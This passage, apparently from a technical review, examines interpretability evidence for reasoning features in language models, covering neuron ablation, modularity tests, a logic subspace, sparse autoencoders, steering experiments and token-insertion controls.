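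The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative version carry misleading information that pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried mean ablation, which doesn't favour a specific wrong answer in this way. The loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. The effect was still selective, since losses in other domains were only about 0.6 points. But the model can evidently do most of this reasoning without useful information from those neurons, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

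The gap between overlap within domains and overlap across them also narrows when more neurons are counted. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Some of this narrowing is inevitable, since larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more. It also fits a small specialised core surrounded by many neurons that contribute a little to everything.

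### Reasoning or subject matter?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so the shared neurons might track a problem's topic without doing any of the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first repeated the analysis with the smallest GPT-2. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in each reasoning domain, where guessing would give 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The test problems alone therefore do not produce the separation found in the larger models. This result is weaker evidence against the subject-matter explanation, because GPT-2 mostly chose the same answer for both versions of a problem. It may not have detected the changed detail at all, whereas a larger model could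 detect it and still do no reasoning of the relevant kind.

In the other, more direct control, they grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to a network trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, and grouping by the best similarity measure scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts could account for. This excess was smallest when the network measured similarity, so subject matter probably explains part, but not all, of the overlap.

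These controls compare prompts but not answers. All the arithmetic tasks end in a number, and Han and colleagues scored neurons at the token just before that number. Neurons that help the model produce numbers, whatever the calculation, could therefore look like arithmetic neurons.

Some minimal pairs also fail to isolate the reasoning they are meant to test. In one physical task about a bottle and a brick, the question changes from which is easier to stack to which is harder. A neuron that represents the fact that bricks stack well would be equally active in both versions, like neuron C in the table of invented numbers, and would score zero. The pair instead picks out neurons that distinguish "easier" from "harder". Another physical task and three of the four logic tasks have the same problem, because they also change only how the question is asked. The other seven physical tasks avoid it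 by changing the situation, for example by replacing a rubber duck dropped in water with an iron chain.

A domain is also much broader than a concept. People form hypotheses about physical questions, such as why a pipe burst, but also about social ones, such as why a friend left early, and formal ones, such as what number comes next in a sequence. If a model used the same "hypothesis" feature for all of them, the neurons for that feature would be among those shared across domains. Han and colleagues found that this overlap was small but well above chance. None of their tasks requires the model to revise a hypothesis or plan a series of actions, so we can't tell from their results whether such neurons exist.

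### How specialised neurons can still be polysemantic

This specialisation is compatible with the evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, because Han and colleagues measured the effects of neurons on 46 tasks, not everything that activates them. A neuron that matters for addition might also respond to bus timetables, and none of the tasks would reveal it. A neuron could also have several jobs within one domain, such as carrying digits in sums and choosing items from lists in Python, which would make it both specialised for formal reasoning and polysemantic. The overlap within domains is low enough to allow this, since a typical pair of tasks shares fewer than a quarter of its top neurons.

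Even neurons that serve two kinds of reasoning equally don't rule out modularity, because the computations may still use separate directions.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test this possibility by multiplying a layer's activation h by a matrix Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh. They then divide the coordinates into one block for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. How much freedom Q must be given to separate the functions indicates how the network arranges them.

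| Level | What Q may do | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | Each function has its own neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | The functions use subspaces at right angles |
| Invertible | Rotate, stretch and slant the axes, within a limit | The functions use separate subspaces, which may be at other angles |

Each level includes the ones above it. Suppose that "hypothesis" has the direction (1, 0) and "plan" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An invertible linear map can give each feature its own coordinate, but a rotation can't, because the directions are not at right angles. If the activation is (h₁, h₂), the new coordinates h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂ equal 1 and 0 for "hypothesis", and 0 and 1 for "plan". Setting one of these coordinates to zero removes one feature and leaves the other intact. This requires at least as many dimensions as features, so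 no linear map could do the same for three features in two dimensions.

To measure the separation, Saha and colleagues remove each block in turn and calculate a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with negative results counted as zero. They tried this on recurrent neural networks, which process an input one time step at a time. One set of networks, with 256 units each, received noisy information about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on each. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6 points, so the index is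 about 0.28. Only invertible maps achieved this, and the index stayed near zero for single units and for rotations.

In the same networks, a direction can predict a signal well even though the network barely needs it for accuracy. A standard regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well and another that predicted the colour signal well. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. The blocks that passed the removal test had about 15 or more dimensions.

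Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 simple tasks and compared two that have little in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The result depended on the units' nonlinear function. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, most units specialised in one task, and the index was already 0.59 for single units. With tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, most units took part in both tasks. The index was then 0.00 when the researchers assigned units by how much each varied in each task, 0.08 with the best reordering they could learn, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after an invertible map. Someone who looked only at single units would have concluded that the tanh network had no modules.

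Flexible maps can create a match that isn't there, so Saha and colleagues ran controls. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching gave an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the real answers. The index also stayed at 0.052 or below for pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, even with the most favourable settings. The method can therefore give a low index when there is nothing to separate, which makes its high scores more convincing.

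For language models, the evidence is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation, but in their methods they describe ablating only the recurrent networks. They tested the language models by retrieval. They trained maps to place sentences close together in one block if they had the same meaning, and in another if they had the same grammatical structure. Then they checked whether a new sentence's nearest neighbours shared its meaning in the first block and its structure in the second.

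In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the syntax block's relative advantage at finding the closest grammatical match was 0.00 for a permutation, 0.85 for a rotation and 0.95 for an invertible map. A value of 1 would mean that the semantic block never found the match. The semantic block's advantage at matching meaning was 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79 for the same three maps. Linear maps can therefore separate the two kinds of information, but these results don't show that the model uses the blocks separately. Saha and colleagues name tests of behaviour as a natural next step. The failure of permutations doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' results on MLP neurons if the activations here come from the residual stream, where single axes have no special role.

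### A small subspace for logical inference

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) ran ablations on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, which are small language models by 2026 standards. The models had to answer without writing a chain of thought. Each problem was a short argument, and the model had to reply 1 if the conclusion followed and 2 if it did not. For example, "If the lamp is new, it is bright. The lamp is bright. Therefore, the lamp is new" is invalid, because an old lamp could also be bright. The 10,720 arguments covered four basic forms, two valid and two invalid, each with and without a negation, in 14 families of phrasing.

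Their method looks for the smallest subspace at a given layer that lets the model do the task when they remove everything else. At every token position, they replace the activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of U are the directions they keep. The later layers then run as usual. They adjust U until the model's output is as close as possible to what it would have been without the change, and repeat the search with different numbers of directions. Afterwards they do the opposite and remove only the subspace they found.

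The subspace had only two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen, and one of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma. When only these dimensions were kept, average accuracy was between 96% and 99% on arguments with new content, new phrasings and made-up words. Removing only these dimensions reduced it to between 50% and 51%, which is chance level. The removal barely affected factual knowledge, recall of word lists, multiplication, performance on a test of ignoring distracting information, or the models' predictions of ordinary text.

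Keeping only the subspace harmed those other abilities, so the two interventions together form a double dissociation between the subspace and the rest of the activation. The harm from keeping only one or two dimensions is weak evidence, because discarding thousands of dimensions would ruin almost any ability. The effect of removing the subspace is much stronger evidence. It shows that judgements of validity pass through a very small part of the activation at that layer, and that the other tested abilities hardly need that part.

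Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace as part of a "core machinery for logic", but it might contain only the model's verdict on whether an argument is valid. All the earlier layers ran normally, so the model could have reached that verdict before the intervention. A single number is enough to store "valid" or "invalid". The number of dimensions needed also fell in later layers, which would fit a model that had finished comparing the premises and was only passing on the result. Probes could detect validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, and Qwen's two dimensions separated valid arguments from invalid ones. In Gemma, a two-dimensional version of the subspace grouped arguments by their form, so it may hold somewhat more than the verdict.

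Another possibility is that the subspace just controls whether the model outputs 1 or 2. This was true in the last layer tested in Qwen, where removing the subspace reduced accuracy to zero on factual questions with the answers 1 and 2 but did not affect the same questions with the answers A and B. At layer 22, removing the subspace barely reduced accuracy on the questions with the answers 1 and 2, so at that depth it does not just control which digit the model outputs.

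The subspace is also not enough for longer deductions. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested the models on a puzzle that gives rules about invented categories, such as "all snicks are cumps", and requires up to three steps to work out whether an individual belongs to one. Accuracy fell when they removed the subspace, so the models seem to use it for these deductions, but accuracy also fell when they kept only the subspace.

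## Finding candidate reasoning features with sparse autoencoders

Kean and Boix-Adsera could search for a logic subspace because they had labels for which arguments were valid. Most reasoning concepts lack such labels, and nobody has a list of the concepts a model might use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without needing labels or a list. Researchers then search that dictionary for entries that might represent uncertainty, planning or backtracking (abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier step).

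### Training the dictionary

For an activation x with n numbers, an encoder computes how strongly each of m dictionary entries is active, and a decoder adds the active entries back together:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Column i of D, written vᵢ, is the direction of SAE feature i, and fᵢ is its strength. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the activation, so that features which share dimensions in the model can have separate entries. Training minimises

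L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Minimizing it alone wouldn't yield useful features, because a dictionary this large can rebuild any activation from a jumble of directions. The second term, the L1 penalty, penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Multiplying each strength by the length of vᵢ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

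Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. Top-K keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. This is what each method does to three invented strengths, if the directions have length 1 and are at right angles:

| Strength before | L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Top-K, K = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
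|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty lowers every strength by λ/2, the point at which any further saving would cost more in reconstruction error.

The penalty can therefore delete a reasoning signal that is spread over many directions while keeping one tied to a single word. Suppose reasoning text moves the activation 3 units along one direction for the word "wait", and 3 units in total spread evenly over 100 other directions that vary with the content of the reasoning. Each of the 100 gets a strength of 0.3, so the penalty deletes them all and keeps "wait" at 2.5. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this for a simplified model, in which the surviving part of the spread-out component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions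 grows. They prove a similar theorem for Top-K. Their model takes the dictionary as given, but a real SAE learns its directions and might give a common combination its own entry, so it would not necessarily lose the spread-out component.

### Contrasting reasoning with plain text

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too large to read through. The commonest shortcut is to run the model on reasoning text and on plain text, and keep the entries that are much more active on the first. Ma and colleagues record each entry's highest activation in each text, then rank the entries by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of their typical spread:

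d = (a₁ − a₂) / s, where s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here a₁ and s₁ are the entry's average and standard deviation over the n₁ reasoning texts, and a₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for plain text. If an entry averages 2.4 on reasoning and 0.9 on plain text, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both, d is 1.5. Ma and colleagues take the 100 highest-ranking entries as candidates.

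Any other difference between the two sets of texts will also raise d. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tried to avoid differences of style by comparing good reasoning with bad. They took solutions that earned high or low rewards during reinforcement learning and trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 entries on Llama 3.1 8B's activations. A small set of entries separated the two classes well, but 99% of the good solutions ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Three surface cues (length, the box, and whether the reasoning section had been closed) separated the classes with a score of 0.70, against 0.5 for guessing. The chosen entries mostly tracked whether a solution was finished.

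In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared a model's features on the same problem under two different prompts. They gave the model each problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, once alone and once after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They encoded the activation at the last token of each prompt with a sparse autoencoder, copied selected feature strengths from the second run into the first, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer rose.

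The models were Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Both were small even then. Pythia-2.8B is about a third the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in the other studies here, and Pythia-70M is about half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

In the larger model, copying the 20 features whose strengths differed most between the two runs usually made the correct answer more likely. With the larger of two dictionary sizes, copying just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which is about a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the 70M model, copying features did not reliably help and often did harm. Chen and colleagues called this a "clear scale threshold" in 2025, but two model sizes can only support a claim of contrast, which is all the published version makes.

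Features picked at random often did better than those with the largest differences. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, selecting features by contrast would be worse than picking them at random.

But the explanation may be less interesting. They trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, so entry 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to entry 500 in the other, and their article does not explain how they paired the entries. Without a proper pairing, even the "top" features would be nearly arbitrary.

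It is also doubtful that the swapped features have much to do with reasoning. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any chain of thought, and in the larger model they came from layer 2 of 32. The features may only indicate that the prompt contains worked solutions. GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of 50 features from each condition in the larger model, and these predicted the features' activity slightly better with worked examples (an average score of 0.056) than without (−0.013). The difference is statistically significant, but even the higher score means that the descriptions predicted almost nothing.

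### Activity around reasoning words

Another way to choose candidates is to look for entries that are active around words people use when thinking aloud. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) compared the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with standard solutions to the same problems. They chose ten of the words that were much more frequent in the reasoning text, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Banning these words from the model's output cut its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 20.0%, while banning random words cut it only to 48.6%.

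They then gave each SAE feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = Hᵢ^α × μᵢ(near) / Σⱼ μⱼ(near) − μᵢ(far) / Σⱼ μⱼ(far)

Here μᵢ(near) is the feature's average activation in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and μᵢ(far) is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of the dictionary's total activity. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

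Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

where pᵢ(r) is the fraction that falls around word r. It is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 for a feature that responds to only one word. The exponent α, which they set to 0.7, controls how much an uneven spread costs.

Suppose a feature has 0.4% of all activity near reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.3%. If it responds only to "wait", Hᵢ is 0 and the score falls to −0.1%, so the formula filters out features that detect a single word. But if it responds equally to "maybe" and "perhaps" and to none of the other eight, as a feature for tentative hypotheses might, Hᵢ is 0.30 and the score is only 0.07%. ReasonScore therefore favours features for deliberation in general over features for one reasoning concept.

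Galichin and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B), a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its larger model. Each activation consisted of 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder's dictionary had 65,536 entries. About 85 entries were active at a time, and together they accounted for 84.2% of the variation in the activations. This method can't detect anything the model represents in the other 15.8%.

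They kept the 200 entries with the highest scores and read text that activated each one. They saw a consistent pattern in 46 of them, which they labelled uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The other 154 were too ambiguous to classify. GPT-4o then compared the model's output at different steering strengths and assigned the 46 to groups such as "self-correction and backtracking" and "exploration of multiple methods".

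The researchers added each feature to the model's activations at twice its highest normal strength to see what it does. The table gives the accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
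|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 25953, exploration | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| 4395, reflection | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 3942, chosen because it shortens answers | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 13.4 points amounts to four more correct answers, and a rise to 56.7% amounts to one. Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the features they tested because they did best among the 46 on MATH-500, so the later gains on MATH-500 are partly a result of selection. They compared steering only with no steering, so we don't know what steering with a random feature at the same strength would have done. Accuracy also improved without longer reasoning. The uncertainty feature gave the largest gain on AIME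 with slightly shorter reasoning, while feature 16778, which lengthened reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5%, added one correct answer on AIME.

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether these features exist before a model learns to write long chains of thought. They trained an SAE on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, then continued its training on reasoning text, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. Reasoning text alone produced close matches for 4% of the 46 features, and the reasoning model with ordinary text produced none. With both, the share with close matches rose to 51% or 60%, depending on which was introduced first. They conclude that the features emerge from reasoning training. The result for ordinary text calls for some caution, because the reasoning model presumably had the features all along, but the SAE did not learn them until it was trained on text that activated them.

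### Backtracking without a large dictionary

Researchers can also find directions for reasoning behaviours without an SAE. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label passages of reasoning in which a model backtracks, expresses uncertainty or tests an example against its working hypothesis. For each label, they averaged the activations over all matching passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model may be deciding to change course. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get one direction per behaviour.

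They tested these directions on 50 new tasks in three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained in the same way as R1-Llama-8B. Adding a direction made the corresponding behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made that behaviour less frequent. Most behaviours had distinct directions. Because the backtracking direction is an average, it still includes anything that tends to accompany backtracking, such as doubt or returning to the problem's wording.

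*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a backtracking direction computed from the activations of a base model, which had no reasoning training. Adding this direction to the reasoning version of the model caused that version to backtrack.

This seems to contradict Galichin and colleagues, but their result may depend on how R1-Llama-8B learned to reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with their reasoning versions. For each base model, they trained one vector per type of reasoning step. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model's activations determined when to add each vector. This recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when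 it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, as R1-Llama-8B did. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. New features in R1-Llama-8B would fit that account, although the backtracking direction suggests that imitation also reuses some existing features.

### Effects on the next word

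A feature that is active during backtracking may not cause it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, therefore choose features by the words they make more likely. The model multiplies its final residual stream vector by a matrix U to get token scores, so for an SAE feature i with vector vᵢ, the product vᵢᵀU estimates how much the feature raises each token's score. They keep a feature if the ten tokens whose scores it raises most include at least two keywords for a reasoning strategy, and if it raises the score of each of those keywords by at least a set amount. The keywords for hypothesis reasoning are "maybe", "perhaps", "assume", "suppose" and "if", and those for planning are "let", "need", "planning" and "decomposition".

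This left 143 of 65,536 features in R1-Llama-8B and 357 in Qwen3-8B for the five strategies they studied. Next they steered with each remaining feature while the model continued 50 partly written solutions, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed more of the strategy than an unsteered continuation did. In the final tests, three language models voted on each case. The table shows how often steering succeeded on new AIME problems. The second column gives results for raising the keywords' scores directly, and the third gives results for directions made by averaging labelled passages, as in the work on backtracking.

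| Strategy and model | Keywords raised | Averaged direction | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, R1-Llama-8B | 49% | 82% | 86% |
| Planning, Qwen3-8B | 61% | 85% | 92% |
| Backtracking, R1-Llama-8B | 30% | 67% | 69% |
| Backtracking, Qwen3-8B | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| Hypotheses, R1-Llama-8B | 32% | 34% | 41% |
| Hypotheses, Qwen3-8B | 56% | 52% | 65% |

Hypothesis reasoning was the hardest of the five strategies to induce in three of the four combinations of model and test set. On AIME, its SAE feature beat keyword boosting by only 9 points in each model. Fang and colleagues don't report how often a random direction would succeed. Because the judges only had to find more of the strategy in one text than in another, some successes must be luck, and a 41% success rate may not be far above chance.

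The gap is much larger for planning and backtracking, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the features encode strategies and do more than promote keywords. However, the main experiments steer at the last layer, which weakens this evidence.

If the added feature enters at that layer's output, no attention or MLP block comes after it, so it can only change the next-token scores, and in much the same way at every step. It then works like a long weighted list of words, which would naturally do better than four or five keywords. The model's later reasoning changes because it has to continue from different words. Fang and colleagues' tests at other layers of Qwen3-8B are more informative because later blocks still process the added direction. Steering stayed effective from about layer 20 onwards.

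They also compared their selection method with ReasonScore. In R1-Llama-8B, 61% of the features their method picked could induce a strategy, compared with 33% for ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. However, selection by word scores can also miss useful directions. It would have rejected the backtracking direction from the base model, which does not point towards backtracking words at all. Directions from later layers did point towards such words but were worse at making the model backtrack.

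### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Even a perfect selection method is limited to the entries in the dictionary, which may divide a concept in unhelpful ways.

An SAE may split one concept into several features. A small dictionary might have one feature for backtracking, while a larger one has separate features for correcting an arithmetic slip, giving up on a proof and rereading the question. Removing one of these would leave the model able to backtrack in the other situations, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that backtracking doesn't depend on that feature. Fang and colleagues may have run into this splitting. When they used steering to correct wrong answers, they kept three features per strategy because different features may work in different contexts.

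*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies absorption, in which a narrow dictionary entry activates instead of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. If the model represents "hypothesis" as (1, 0) and "medical" as (0, 1), a medical hypothesis produces (1, 1). A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs this by activating both at strength 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with "hypothesis" and a combined entry, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it equally well by activating only the combined entry at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary if medical hypotheses are common. Its "hypothesis" entry is active for hypotheses about burst pipes or late trains but inactive for hypotheses about measles, even though the model represents "hypothesis" the same way in all three cases.

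The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) concludes that the method does not find a single standard set of features. For example, a small dictionary might describe the start of a proof with two entries, "planning" and "mathematics", while a larger one might have a single entry for planning a proof. Neither description is wrong, so a model may have no fixed number of planning features.

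Very small SAE dictionaries are more repeatable. To sort reasoning steps into types, Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 entries on activations averaged over whole sentences. When they retrained one with 15 entries from five random starting points, an average of 93.3% of the entries matched between any two runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. An SAE finds directions that account for variation in the activations, but these may not be the directions that drive the model's behaviour, so they trained separate vectors for steering.

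### How far the candidates have come

These studies have found directions that are active around recognisable kinds of reasoning text and that, when added to a model's activations, make it write more such text. This is some evidence that adding a direction is enough to produce a way of writing, but it is not yet evidence of a feature for forming a hypothesis or choosing a plan. Ma and colleagues found that many candidate features chosen by contrasting reasoning text with other text respond to particular words.

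There is much less evidence that models depend on these features. In a preliminary test on R1-Llama-8B, Fang and colleagues subtracted a feature for checking an answer by a second method. Such checks fell from 13 to 9 per solution, the reasoning became 14% shorter, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem. Much of the work also uses this model, which is far smaller than 2026 frontier systems and learned its reasoning style by imitation.

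## Testing whether a candidate follows reasoning or its wording

A feature that only detects a word can appear to represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature that detects only the word "wait". It will be more active on a model's reasoning than on ordinary web text, because reasoning models write "wait" often. Adding it to the activations will make "wait" more likely, and the model may then reconsider its answer, since that usually follows the word in reasoning text. A researcher who selected the feature by comparing texts and then tested it by steering could wrongly conclude that it represents backtracking. Ma and colleagues then tested how often candidate features respond to wording instead of reasoning.

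Their tests amount to three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is more active on reasoning than on other text.
- Text without reasoning does not activate it, even if that text contains words and phrases that usually accompany reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

Selecting candidates by contrasting reasoning text with plain text checks only the first criterion.

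### Why sparsity may favour a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues' theorem about the L1 penalty gives a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It varies randomly and equally across k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1, so each of those directions has a typical strength of only b/√(k − 1).

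Since the L1 penalty takes λ/2 off every strength and deletes smaller ones, the cue keeps a − λ/2, however many other directions there are. For the varying part, the theorem limits the expected energy that survives (the sum of the squared strengths) to at most

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off, λ/2, divided by the typical strength in one direction. It grows with the number of directions, which is why the bound shrinks so fast.

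With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue and the varying part both start with an energy of 1. The cue's strength falls to 0.75, which leaves it an energy of 0.56. The varying part does much worse:

| Other directions (k − 1) | Typical strength in each | u | Bound on surviving energy | Exact expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

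The last column uses the exact formula from the proof, which shows that the bound is generous.

Top-K decoding loses the varying part more slowly. It nearly always keeps all of a strong cue, but at most a fraction K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the other energy. For K = 10, this upper bound is 57% with k = 256 directions and 5% with k = 4,096.

The theorem on sparse decoding is a good reason to suspect that candidates follow cues, but only experiments can show whether they do, because reasoning in a real model may not produce a signal of the shape the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that all the dictionary's directions are at right angles, which is impossible for an SAE with more entries than the activation has dimensions. It treats the variation in reasoning as pure noise, but real reasoning probably has recurring patterns that a trained dictionary could learn. Neither result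 covers the SAEs that Ma and colleagues used for Gemma 3, which were trained with a penalty on the number of active entries.

### Inserting a few words into plain text

The experiments covered six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, all small by 2026 standards. Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections, one of solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and the other of step-by-step answers to questions on many subjects. For plain text they used the Pile, a large and varied body of English writing. They cut every text to at most 64 tokens and selected the 100 SAE features with the highest Cohen's d for each combination of model, layer and collection.

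Even these top candidates separated the two kinds of text only moderately, with average d values between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. If activations followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning text has a 71% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a random plain text.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then listed the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into plain passages, usually three tokens in a passage of 64. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting them at the start, scattering them, or adding sequences of two or three, and kept the result with the largest effect.

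They called a candidate token-driven if the insertion produced a d of at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. Candidates below 0.2, or without a statistically significant effect, were context-dependent. The results for the mathematics collection show how much the models differ:

| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
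|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to inserted tokens across 22 configurations. That range is correct for the 14 main configurations, but across all 22 it is 43% to 96%. The low figure came from the Gemma 2 models, and the high one from ranking Gemma-3-4B's features by how often each was active.

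These totals include the weak effects. With 500 passages on each side, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, so most of the weak effects are probably real, but they are small. A d of 0.2 means that an altered passage activates the feature more than an unaltered one only about 56% of the time. Without the weakly token-driven candidates, the totals fall to 29% to 75% in the main configurations and 8% to 20% in the two Gemma 2 models, so inserting individual words strongly affects many candidates in some models and far fewer in others.

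Inserted words also explain only part of the difference between reasoning and plain text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so on a typical passage insertion closed just over a third of the gap.

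### Counterexamples written by a language model

A candidate that doesn't respond to single words may still respond to a phrase or a style. To check this, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 context-dependent candidates per configuration. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that most activated a candidate, and Gemini proposed a pattern the candidate might be detecting. In each round, Gemini then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original reasoning with different vocabulary and grammar.

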